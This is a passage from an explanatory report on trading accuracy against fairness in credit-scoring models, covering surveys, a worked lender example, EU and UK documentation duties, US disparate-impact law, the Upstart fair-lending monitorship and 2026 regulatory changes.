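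The interviewee who gave the KS example also pointed out an inconsistency. Lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, yet treat a similar loss as unacceptable when it would narrow a gap. A KS of 0.49 is only 2% below 0.50. The comparison is a good reply to a firm that calls any loss unsafe, but it doesn't establish how much loss to tolerate. A fairer model's performance will also decline as conditions change, adding to the initial loss.

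Many lenders don't let modellers see applicants' race or ethnicity, and often withhold the results of the disparity tests too. They fear that using this information to build a model could count as discrimination. One engineer said that reviewers would tell modellers to change a model without showing them the results, so the modellers didn't know how to fix it. Another engineer left a job partly because of this separation. Modellers, who are best placed to find a better option, may therefore never see the trade-off table.

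Some firms have begun to relax the barrier between modellers and demographic data. At one, modellers can get an automatic estimate of a model's disparity without seeing anyone's race. The firm limits the number of runs because a modeller who ran the test 150 times could in effect recover the demographic information. At another, lawyers accepted a search in which staff used group data only to score candidate models after training.

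If a lender wants to use a model despite a disparity, its staff often write a memo for regulators. The memo lists the model's inputs, performance and test results, along with any workable alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. These are sensible things to include, but some interviewees said their firms mainly wanted to show regulators that they had looked for alternatives. Lenders worried more about regulators' examinations than about lawsuits, and several interviewees wanted regulators to specify how much loss of performance is acceptable.

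The interviews show a range of practices but not how common each is. Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their own firms too favourably. The interviews also took place before recent federal changes weakened the oversight that drove much of this work.

### Whether people understand the options

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, tested two ways of showing a frontier to people without technical training. They used the COMPAS records to build models that predict reoffending, and let participants move between models with on-screen controls. One version showed each correct or mistaken prediction as a coloured dot, and the other gave the same numbers in sentences. A third group answered the questions without either tool. The researchers assigned participants to the three groups at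 random and analysed the results from 286 people.

| Tool | People | Correct answers about trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 37% |
| Dots | 93 | 56% |
| Sentences | 86 | 66% |

Both tools clearly helped, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant, so a lender can reasonably present its options in plain sentences with numbers. But even people who read the sentences answered wrongly or said "don't know" a third of the time, and the test had only two questions about trade-offs.

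People without a tool rated their understanding at 5.3 out of 7, and those with one rated theirs only about 0.2 points higher. Asking a committee whether it understands the options is therefore a poor check. A question with a definite answer, such as how many people would lose a loan under the 60/55 rule, would be better.

About 22% of participants picked the model with the least disparity and 17% the one with the fewest errors, while the rest chose something in between. On the curve for race, reducing the disparity from 158 people to 21 raised the number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651. If these counts cover all 3,000 defendants in that dataset, the fairest model was wrong 55% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A presenter should include a comparison like this so that nobody chooses such a model unknowingly.

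Even careful readers can misunderstand technical terms. Yu and colleagues report that people leaned towards reducing false negatives, but their explanation of this result can be read to mean the opposite. A lender should write "people who would repay but are refused" instead of "false negatives".

After using a tool, 22% of participants trusted the predictions more and 25% trusted them less. Some appreciated seeing how the model worked, while others concluded that researchers could adjust it to produce almost any result. Trust is a poor measure of how good a presentation is, because someone who discovers that a model makes many mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

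Yu and colleagues also interviewed six criminal-justice experts, all of whom identified the trade-offs correctly. One said that the tool could make a trade-off clear but "cannot help with the normative questions".

### What people say they prefer

Bosri and colleagues asked people to choose among four systems that differed in fairness and accuracy. The systems ranged from one that strongly favoured brunettes but otherwise gave correct results to one that favoured nobody but gave highly incorrect results. Each participant considered one scenario, and only some answered this question. In the prison scenario, 80% chose one of the two more accurate systems, compared with 78% in insurance, 75% in mortgages and 68% in hiring. Responses leaned significantly towards the most accurate option in every scenario except hiring.

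Many participants thought that wrong results were themselves unfair. Some also considered it less harmful to favour one group than to disadvantage another, although the two can have the same effect. The researchers chose the word "favour" because harsher wording might have led people to give socially acceptable answers, and they acknowledge that other wording could have changed the results. Hair colour also lacks the history that makes racial disparities serious.

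The options were also more extreme than most measured trade-offs. To remove the bias completely, participants had to accept "highly incorrect" results, whereas the six-band lender can close its gap by lowering its accuracy from 78.0% to 75.2%. The survey suggests that many people would reject fairness if it made a system very inaccurate, but it doesn't show what they would think of losing 0.8 points of accuracy.

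Other studies reached different conclusions about which kind of fairness people want. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) found that equal selection rates came closest to participants' judgements, though participants gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were high. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) estimated that participants favoured equal accuracy across groups and gave little weight to equal misclassification rates. These two requirements are equivalent as usually defined, because the misclassification rate is one minus the accuracy. The difference in their estimated weights may therefore come partly from the estimation method.

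An average can also hide disagreement. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) grouped participants in a job-matching study into five clusters. Two clusters had no particular preference among fairness metrics and disagreed about which kind of predictive performance mattered. The other three cared about fairness but preferred different metrics, and only one tended to prioritise the ratio of selection rates. Preferences may differ between countries too. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) reviews earlier surveys, including two by Saha and others with 147 and 349 participants, and argues that researchers need to compare answers across countries.

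A lender therefore shouldn't take a weight for fairness from a published survey. It can consult its own applicants, but it needs to give them time. Participants in Bosri and colleagues' survey spent an average of 15 minutes. For *I think this is fair* (2025), researchers met each participant in person for about 110 minutes. These participants chose which characteristics to protect, picked a metric for each, set the largest acceptable departure from perfect fairness, and then reconsidered their priorities. A small panel that works through the lender's actual options in this way is likely to give more considered answers than a quick poll.

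### Seeing the options before choosing

People may not know which trade-off they would accept until they see how a system performs under different settings, as Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues point out in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (2025). A different team, Gupta and colleagues, built a procedure around this idea in *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), which recalculated German lending rules in terms of profit and benefit to borrowers.

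The procedure involves a decision-maker, such as a lender, the people it decides about, and a "social planner", such as a regulator, who judges how the benefits are shared. The developer first records how much the lender and the applicants gain or lose from each combination of decision and outcome. The developer then calculates the lender's profit and the average benefit to each group under many possible rules. The regulator might want those averages to be as equal as possible, or the worse-off group's average to be as high as possible. The developer removes the dominated rules, and the parties review the remaining ones and then discuss which to use.

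For the six-band lender, suppose a repaid loan is worth one unit to the borrower and a refusal is worth nothing. The table shows the total benefit per 100 applicants in group B, the worse-off group, under two assumptions about the harm from a default.

| Rule | Default harm is one-third of a unit | Default harm is two-thirds of a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 70/45 (baseline) | 31.0 | 27.5 |
| 70/55 | 33.0 | 27.5 |
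| 60/55 | 33.0 | 27.5 |
| 60/60 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| 70/70 | 34.0 | 25.0 |

Group B benefits most from 70/70 if defaults cause the smaller amount of harm. If they cause the larger amount, 70/70 is the worst rule for B, and a regulator concerned only with the worse-off group has no reason to leave the baseline. The parties may therefore find that they disagree about how much harm defaults cause, which they can investigate, rather than about how much they value fairness.

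Gupta and colleagues also measure how much room for negotiation a set of rules provides. They calculate the area covered by all combinations of profit and fairness that the rules can match or beat, as a share of the largest possible area. Making some decisions at random, especially near the cut-off, can add useful rules, though the gain may be substantial or negligible. On the German credit data, with the same rule required for both groups and equal benefits as the goal, random decisions increased the share from 0.18 to 0.35 on the training records but only from 0.29 to 0.31 on the test records. On a second lending dataset, Home Credit, the test figure rose from 0.01 to 0.30.

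The researchers chose the gains and losses in these experiments themselves, and no applicants or regulators took part. The experiments show that the calculation is feasible, but not that the parties would reach a better decision or even agree.

The alternative is to ask people for weights first. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets stakeholders assign weights to accuracy and eight fairness metrics, all written as ratios similar to the AIR. The eight metrics come from three choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to treat differences in estimated merit as legitimate or as the result of disadvantage, and whether to look at everyone or only at those who qualify. Setting out these choices can help people identify what they disagree about.

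But few people could tell which weight matches their values without seeing the rules that different weights produce. If the lender is willing to lose 0.11 points of accuracy for each point of gap closed, its best choice on the frontier is 70/55. At 0.13 points, its best choice is 60/55, which refuses 60 people who now get loans.

### A one-page record

The decision-maker should be able to see the whole choice on one page, with the technical report available to anyone who wants to check it. Three to five options are usually enough. The example below adds results from a pilot to the six-band lender's earlier results. In the pilot, the lender approved 400 randomly chosen people from group B's 0.4 band and recorded who repaid. Head-counts are per 1,000 applicants.

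| Option | Gap | Correct decisions | People who gain a loan | People who lose a loan | Extra defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/45 (baseline) | 25 points | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| 70/55 | 15 points | 77.2% | 40 in B | 0 | 24 |
| 60/55 | 5 points | 76.0% | 40 in B | 60 in A | 0 |
| 60/60 | 0 points | 75.2% | 60 in B | 60 in A | 14 |
| 70/70 | 0 points | 74.8% | 100 in B | 0 | 66 |

The rest of the page explains the choice.

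| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The lending committee must choose an approval rule for new applicants. |
| Baseline | The current rule approves 70% of group A and 45% of group B. |
| Who gains and loses under the chosen option | Of the 40 people in B who gain a loan, about 16 will repay and 24 will default. Profit falls by $8,000 if each default loses $1,000, or by $32,000 if each loses $2,000. |
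| Uncertainty | The pilot puts the loss of accuracy under 70/55 between 0.4 and 1.2 points (95% interval). We have no repayment records for B's 0.3 band, so the figures for 60/60 and 70/70 are less reliable. |
| What we did not search | We did not test rent-payment data, other kinds of model or a single cut-off for both groups. We did not examine gaps by age or sex. |
| Choice | We will adopt 70/55 if our lawyers confirm that we may use separate cut-offs. |
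| Reasons | It narrows the gap by 10 points and takes no loans away. The 60/55 and 60/60 rules would each refuse 36 people in A who would repay. The 70/70 rule would add 66 defaults, which we consider too harmful to borrowers. |
| Objections | The head of fair lending objects that a 15-point gap remains and that the AIR is 0.79, just below 0.80. |
| Review | We will review the rule after a year, or sooner if fewer than 35% of the newly approved borrowers repay. |

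Another committee could defend 70/70 if it cared more about equal access and could afford the defaults. The page doesn't prove that 70/55 is right, but unlike an entry that cites only "business need", it gives a critic something specific to dispute, such as the harm from default or the decision not to test rent data.

The entry on what the lender did not search shows readers that better rules may exist. If the newly approved borrowers repay more often than expected, the next committee will see from the record of objections that someone had already argued for going further.

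### Duties to record the trade-off

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4*, this documentation must explain what the system is designed to optimise and the main design choices, including assumptions about the people it is intended for. It must also cover "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements for these systems. Those requirements cover accuracy and checks for bias in data, so a choice between accuracy and disparity can fall within this duty.

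The annex doesn't require a frontier or set a maximum loss of accuracy, and a provider might satisfy this part of the annex with a short explanation. The one-page record would give more detail about the alternatives and the people affected, but it wouldn't replace the rest of the documentation. The duty falls on the system's provider, so a bank that buys its score from a vendor should ask for the vendor's record of trade-offs, then record how it chose its own cut-off.

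The EU postponed these rules through a regulation adopted in May 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to help providers comply, the one on quality management. Because the 2026 regulation amended the Act, providers should check the wording of the annex in the latest consolidated version.

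In the 2023 version of its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advised organisations to assess trade-offs, make clear who is accountable for the final decision and have someone independent approve it. It also advised them to document the process, explain the trade-offs to affected people where appropriate and review them regularly. The guidance isn't law, but organisations must be able to show that they comply with data protection law, and a record of the choice can be part of the evidence. A lender could include this record in its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. Parliament changed the law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so the lender should check the current guidance before relying on the 2023 wording.

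## How much lost performance the law asks a firm to accept

The EU and UK rules may require a firm to record a trade-off between performance and fairness. In the US, a firm can be liable under discrimination law for using a model when a less discriminatory alternative would have met its needs. No federal statute or regulation specifies how much performance the firm must give up to use the alternative. Since July 2026, the type of loan and the state have largely determined whether a lender must give up any performance.

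### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

US civil rights law covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but unjustifiably harms one group, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in the employment case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

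In a disparate-impact case, the person suing must first show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The firm must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the firm succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

Suppose someone sued the six-band lender. Its AIR of 0.64 would probably satisfy the first step. At the second, the lender would argue that its score predicts repayment, and it might have to defend its choice of performance measure. The frontier matters at the third step because it shows which alternatives exist and how much accuracy each loses. If an alternative with less disparity dominated the lender's rule, the lender would have little defence.

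But the lender's current rule is already the most accurate available. Suppose a lawful model could match the results of the 70/55 rule, which narrows the gap from 25 points to 15 and lowers accuracy from 78.0% to 77.2%. The court would have to decide whether 77.2% accuracy still meets the lender's needs.

### How good an alternative must be

Courts and agencies have described an adequate alternative in different ways.

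| Authority | Field | What the alternative must be |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, *Wards Cove* (1989) | Employment | "Equally effective" |
| Federal employment regulator (2023) | Employment | "Comparably effective" |
| Federal housing department (2013) | Housing | Able to serve the same interests with less discriminatory effect |
| Bank examiners' procedures (2009) | Credit | "Approximately equally effective" |
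| Official commentary on credit rules (until July 2026) | Credit | Able to "reasonably" meet the business need as well |

In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) trace much of the confusion to employment law. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court required an alternative to be equally effective and treated its cost as relevant. Congress rejected that approach in 1991 and restored the law on alternatives as it had stood the day before the decision, but that law was also unclear. Black and colleagues conclude that an alternative doesn't have to perform identically, and that some added cost doesn't rule it out.

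Some courts still use the phrase "equally effective", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. A federal trial court took it to mean "equivalent, comparable, or commensurate, rather than identical". The housing department declined to use the phrase.

Courts have also ruled both ways on cost. An appeals court held in 1971 that the administrative expense of changing a discriminatory practice doesn't by itself justify keeping it. Other courts have rejected expensive alternatives, particularly when it was unclear whether they would reduce the disparity. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, took action against the car-finance arms of Honda and Toyota over a policy that let dealers raise customers' interest rates. The agency identified three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue. Black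 and colleagues infer that regulators expected firms to give up some income, although the agency didn't formally present the policies as less discriminatory alternatives.

None of these authorities says how much performance a firm must give up, as a number. The law firm Relman Colfax reviewed them for *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) and found no agency or court that had set a threshold. Under the strictest reading, the six-band lender could reject any alternative that made more mistakes than its current rule. Under the looser readings, a judge would have to decide whether 8 extra mistakes per thousand applicants were too many.

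### A duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that firms should have to search for less discriminatory models themselves. They start from model multiplicity, the existence of many models that predict about equally well but make different decisions about individuals. In their illustration, two models each classify 80% of people correctly, but only one selects men and women at very different rates. They conclude that a less discriminatory model with the same accuracy almost always exists. If a firm could have found one with reasonable effort, it can't credibly call its own model "necessary".

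They would therefore make the search part of the second step, where the firm has to justify its practice. The firm has the data and the training code, and its developers already compare many models to find the most accurate one. The person suing usually has none of this. The idea has some precedent, since federal employment guidelines from 1978 require an employer to make a reasonable search for alternatives when justifying a test. But the 1991 employment statute and the housing department's 2013 rule both put the burden of proving an alternative on the person suing.

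To meet the proposed duty, a firm would need to know or estimate applicants' group membership and measure disparities before and after it starts using a model. It would also need procedures for searching for alternative models and deciding when to adopt one, and a record of why it stopped searching. Black and colleagues think a firm should search harder when the disparity is larger. They note that adding a disparity measure to an existing hyperparameter search takes little extra work. Collecting new features takes more, but a firm should do it if the gain in accuracy would justify the work.

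A duty to search would uncover more alternatives, but it wouldn't settle how much performance a firm must give up to adopt one. Black and colleagues count two models as equally good if their performance differs by less than a threshold that suits the context, but they don't say how to set that threshold. Their claim about multiplicity is also weaker for a model that is already close to the best possible. The six-band lender, for example, can't find a rule that uses the same scores and groups, matches its accuracy and has a smaller gap. Black and colleagues accept that a search may reduce disparity only slightly.

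### Limits on using race or sex

A US lender can't close a racial gap by setting a lower cut-off for one race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Regulation B that implements the Act, a lender generally may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. If the six-band lender's groups are racial, every alternative in its table breaks this rule, because each one uses separate cut-offs. Its committee chose 70/55 on condition that lawyers approved the separate cut-offs, and the lawyers would have to refuse. Age is treated differently because lenders may favour applicants aged 62 or over, so the same cut-offs could be lawful if group B consisted of older people.

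A lender can still look for a different score that applies the same formula to everyone. The legal risk depends partly on when the developer uses group membership.

| Method | Use of group membership | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs by race | In every decision | Regulation B generally forbids it |
| Training a model to equalise approval rates | While fitting the model | May raise legal concerns, according to Black and colleagues |
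| Choosing among finished models | Only when testing them | Lawful, according to Black and colleagues |

Some lawyers think that even the last method became doubtful in 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions. Black and colleagues reply that the court applied a constitutional clause that doesn't directly bind private firms. They add that a developer who compares the effects of two models isn't making a decision about any individual because of race. That distinction is persuasive when the developer only drops an input or changes a setting, but less so when training produces a model that approximates separate cut-offs, as happened with the algorithm that Wilms and Heitz examined.

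The current commentary on Regulation B also forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, if the lender intends them to advantage or disadvantage people. A lender that added an input mainly because it identified members of group B could therefore be at risk of breaking this rule, even if it meant to help them. Its developers should be able to explain how each input relates to repayment.

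### Testing Upstart's model

The most detailed public record of a search for an alternative concerns Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to assess applicants for consumer loans funded by banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

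Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where one racial minority made up most of the students would rank equally, on average, with other colleges.

The monitor estimated applicants' race and compared approval rates. It would look for an alternative if a group's AIR was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.80, and the difference was statistically significant. Black applicants were the only group with an AIR below 0.90 relative to non-Hispanic white applicants, and this was true in each of the three quarters examined between early 2021 and early 2022. The public reports don't give the exact ratios. Relman Colfax cautioned that a ratio below 0.90 doesn't prove a violation, and that credit models often have such a disparity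 for at least one group.

The monitor's team generated alternatives by using an optimisation program to try many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs. They also varied the hyperparameters, then measured each retrained model's performance and disparities. They would not recommend a model that created a significant disparity for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted that group's risk much less accurately. The improvement for Black applicants had to be statistically significant but could be any size.

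The search had two important limits. It aimed to reduce disparities only in predicted default, although Upstart's model also predicts early repayment, which affects how much interest investors receive. The team also had no repayment records for refused applicants, as is usual in lending.

### How the monitor defined comparable performance

Upstart measures its model's performance with a confidential formula that the monitor called the Error Metric. It covers both default and early repayment, and lower values are better. Upstart divides its past borrowers into equal parts, called folds, then trains the model on all but one fold and tests it on the remaining one. It repeats this with each fold left out in turn and averages the results.

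With five folds, the monitor estimated that the average had a standard error of 10 points. It expected the average to fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time. It called these ranges Uncertainty Intervals and chose the narrower one as its standard, so an alternative counted as comparable if its average error was no more than 10 points above the baseline's. Upstart's own comparisons use at least 15 folds, which would have reduced the margin to about 5 points.

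The monitor reasoned that Upstart uses its model knowing that performance will vary, so it must consider any result within the likely range good enough for its business. Upstart would therefore struggle to argue that an alternative model that performs within that range was not good enough.

The monitor also tested whether a difference of this size would last. It trained two models on about four years of loans made before December 2018, one with all of Upstart's inputs and one designed to reduce the disparity for Black borrowers. The second model's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the first quarter of 2019. The monitor divided the 2019 loans into five parts, and the second model did better in two of them.

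Information from the test period had already influenced the second model before this out-of-time test, because the team had used data up to early 2021 to choose which inputs the model should drop. The team also had to use a simpler model than Upstart's full system. Relman Colfax acknowledged both problems and interpreted the result cautiously.

### Results for two alternatives

Most of the alternatives performed too poorly or didn't improve the AIR enough. The monitor concentrated on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. (They are unrelated to the invented lender's models with the same numbers.)

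| Change from Upstart's baseline | Monitor's Model 2 | Monitor's Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error Metric | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their annual rate of return | −0.45 points | −1.27 points |

Both models raised approval rates for Black applicants and improved the AIR for Black and Hispanic applicants. In this analysis, the monitor's Model 4 brought every group's AIR to at least 0.90, but its error was outside the 10-point margin. Of the models within that margin, Model 2 produced the largest improvement for Black applicants, and it would also have met the 5-point margin.

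Upstart receives a fee for each loan an applicant accepts, so its direct revenue would rise under either model. The banks and investors would bear the expected loss, but Upstart could suffer later if they moved their money elsewhere.

The profit estimates assume that the baseline model predicts every applicant's risk correctly, so any model that disagrees with it will tend to look worse. But in a check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models, including the baseline, predicted too many defaults, and the monitor's Model 4 did so least. The actual fall in profit could therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

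Approving more people can also harm them if they can't repay, so the monitor compared how well the models identified defaulters. Its Model 2 did as well as the baseline at every level of risk. Its Model 4 missed more of the people who defaulted, but was more often right when it predicted a default. (One sentence in the report has the first of these results the wrong way round, but the conclusion that follows it is consistent with this reading.)

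Relman Colfax wrote that it would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced the baseline model by the time Relman Colfax finished the analysis. It therefore recommended that Upstart apply the method to later models. Relman Colfax also hadn't checked whether Model 2 would predict risk much less accurately for some groups, although its own conditions required this.

### The impasse

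Upstart accepted most of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger and a disparity test before every model update. But the two sides never agreed on when an alternative model performs well enough, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

Upstart argued that the monitor's standard would reduce accuracy by an unacceptable amount. It said a traditional bank might tolerate a small loss of accuracy, but Upstart's business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible, because the investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. It also objected to the monitor's statistical method, which checked whether the alternative model's average was within the range of likely values for the baseline. Upstart instead tests both models on the same folds and measures the difference between them directly.

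Relman Colfax replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter to the business. Developers tune the baseline to do well on the chosen metric, so a fairer model will often do slightly worse. If a firm insists on equal performance, it will "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative, and its testing may become "window-dressing". Upstart said its approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor didn't verify this.

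Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme, through which ECOA lets lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups on better terms. The programme would have used applicants' neighbourhoods to offer some groups lower interest rates. The monitor and the two advocacy organisations declined to help design or endorse it, and gave no view on its merits. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without an agreement or a court ruling on the standard.

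### Testing both arguments

Upstart's method for measuring a loss was better because a paired comparison is much more precise. A model's performance can fall well inside the baseline's range and still be reliably worse than the baseline's.

The monitor's standard also depends on the number of test records. Suppose the six-band lender applied it to an alternative with 77.2% accuracy. On 1,000 records, the baseline's accuracy of 78.0% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the alternative would count as comparable. On 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.4 points and the same alternative would fail, although it still loses 8 correct decisions per thousand applicants. A firm with little data would therefore have to accept larger losses than a firm with a lot, regardless of what either business needs.

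Relman Colfax is also inconsistent about what the interval measures. A footnote describes it as the range for a single new fold, but the 10-point figure is for the average of five folds. If the folds are independent, the error on a single fold would typically vary by about 22 points. By that measure, the monitor's Model 4 would have passed as well.

A firm may accept that a model will sometimes perform at the low end of its likely range, yet still object to a model that performs that poorly on average. Similarly, a commuter whose train takes between 25 and 35 minutes puts up with an occasional 35-minute journey but would object to a route that averaged 35 minutes.

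However, a firm can't verify that a model meets the strict standard Upstart preferred, because no statistical test can prove that two models perform exactly equally. A test can only show that the loss is probably smaller than some stated amount, so even a firm that demands equality has to choose a tolerance. The firm could instead reject any alternative with a detectable loss, but Relman Colfax was right that a detectable difference isn't necessarily important. With enough data, the firm would reject alternatives over trivial losses. For example, if two models disagree about 4% of people, 10 million test records are enough to detect a loss of 0.02 percentage points, or two extra mistakes per 10,000 applicants.

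A firm's other decisions are better evidence of how much lost performance it can tolerate. Upstart usually replaces a model only if the new one improves the Error Metric by at least 1 point, because an update costs money. This suggests it places little value on differences below 1 point, though it doesn't show that a loss of 4.8 points is harmless. The interviews with lending staff suggested similar evidence, which is how far a lender lets a model's performance decline before rebuilding it.

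The out-of-time test only weakly supports the monitor, because it covered one pair of models and one quarter of later loans, and the report gives no uncertainty interval for the 0.4-point difference. If the difference had stayed close to zero over several later periods, with the inputs chosen from earlier data, Upstart's claim of an unacceptable loss would have been much harder to defend.

A sounder approach would combine the two methods. The firm would set a tolerance in business terms, such as the largest fall in investors' returns it could justify, and check the interval from a paired comparison against that tolerance. For the monitor's Model 2, the parties would have had to discuss whether a 3.6% fall in investors' profit was a realistic estimate and whether Upstart could accept it, questions that are closer to the legal one than the number of folds is.

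The Upstart monitorship shows that a limited search can reduce a disparity in a real lending model. Black and colleagues cite it as evidence that a deliberate search can find alternatives with equivalent performance, but the alternatives were equivalent only under the monitor's 10-point margin, which Upstart never accepted.

### Federal law in December 2026

Upstart and its monitor were arguing about a federal credit standard that the CFPB has since removed. From 1977, Regulation B had included a provision stating that Congress intended an "effects test", or disparate impact, to apply to lending. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, replaced it with a provision stating that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The change took effect on 21 July, a date the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official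 Staff Commentary on Regulation B* also gives. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The CFPB argues that ECOA bans discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race or sex, but doesn't refer to effects, as other statutes do in language that courts have relied on. The CFPB acknowledges that congressional reports from the 1970s support disparate-impact claims. The Senate's 1976 report said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the new rule contradicts 50 years of consistent practice by Congress, courts and regulators. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA permits disparate-impact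 claims, so both readings remain open.

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) lists the three changes they challenge: the removal of disparate impact, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, and new limits on special purpose credit programmes. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule.

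Even if the plaintiffs win, lenders may have some protection for decisions they make now, because ECOA protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. This protection doesn't cover claims under other laws.

Lenders also have less room to use special purpose credit programmes, which Upstart suggested as a compromise. The April rule set new limits on them, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reported in June that the CFPB had withdrawn its earlier guidance on how to set them up.

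The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many lenders that aren't banks, works under the same amended regulation. In 2024 Black and colleagues suggested that the FTC could require firms to search for less discriminatory models. But an executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows, and required officials including the FTC's chair to review pending cases based on it.

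Neither the order nor the CFPB's rule can remove disparate impact from a statute. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The consequences for a firm therefore depend on what it uses its model to decide.

| Decision | Main federal law | Disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Car or personal loan | ECOA | Excluded by Regulation B, subject to the court challenges |
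| Mortgage | ECOA and the Fair Housing Act | Still possible under the Fair Housing Act |
| Hiring | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Still possible, with less federal enforcement |

A mortgage lender should also check the housing department's current regulations, because the department can change the 2013 wording on alternatives even if the Act stays the same.

### State law

The CFPB's rule doesn't repeal state discrimination laws. In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York, Illinois and Washington, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. They describe disparate impact as including unnecessary harm to a group when less harmful options are available,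 so a firm that ignores a workable alternative could still face a state investigation.

The guidance creates no new duties, and the attorneys general note that the justification for a practice depends on its context. A lender in Massachusetts therefore knows it may have to defend its choice of model, but it has no figure for an acceptable loss of accuracy. It can at least keep a record of its choice, like the six-band lender's one-page summary.

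New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, September 2026). The association argues that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids.

That argument is strong if a lender can narrow its gap only by setting separate cut-offs by race. It is weaker if the lender can get a similar result by dropping an input or changing a training setting, as Upstart's monitor did, because the finished model takes no account of any applicant's race. A lender that has searched thoroughly for such a model and found none would be much better placed to make the association's case than one that has never looked.

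## When no acceptable trade exists

A firm that defends a disparity often says it looked for a fairer model and found no acceptable one. It may be that no model can meet the targets, that the search missed one that does, that the law forbids the models that would work, or that the firm has too little data to tell. The right response depends on which is true, so a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind the firm's statement.

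### Four reasons for finding nothing

Suppose the six-band lender's committee considered four different demands.

| Demand | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| No gap and at least 76% accuracy | The best rule with no gap is 75.2% accurate | No rule meets the targets |
| A gap of at most 5 points and at least 75% accuracy | The best of fifty trained models is 74.5% accurate at that gap, but the limit is 76.0% | None was found |
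| A gap of at most 15 points and at least 77% accuracy | The 70/55 rule qualifies, but it uses separate cut-offs by race | The options are forbidden |
| A gap of at most 15 points and a loss of at most 1 point of accuracy | In a test, the 70/55 rule lost between 0.4 and 1.2 points | The data can't tell |

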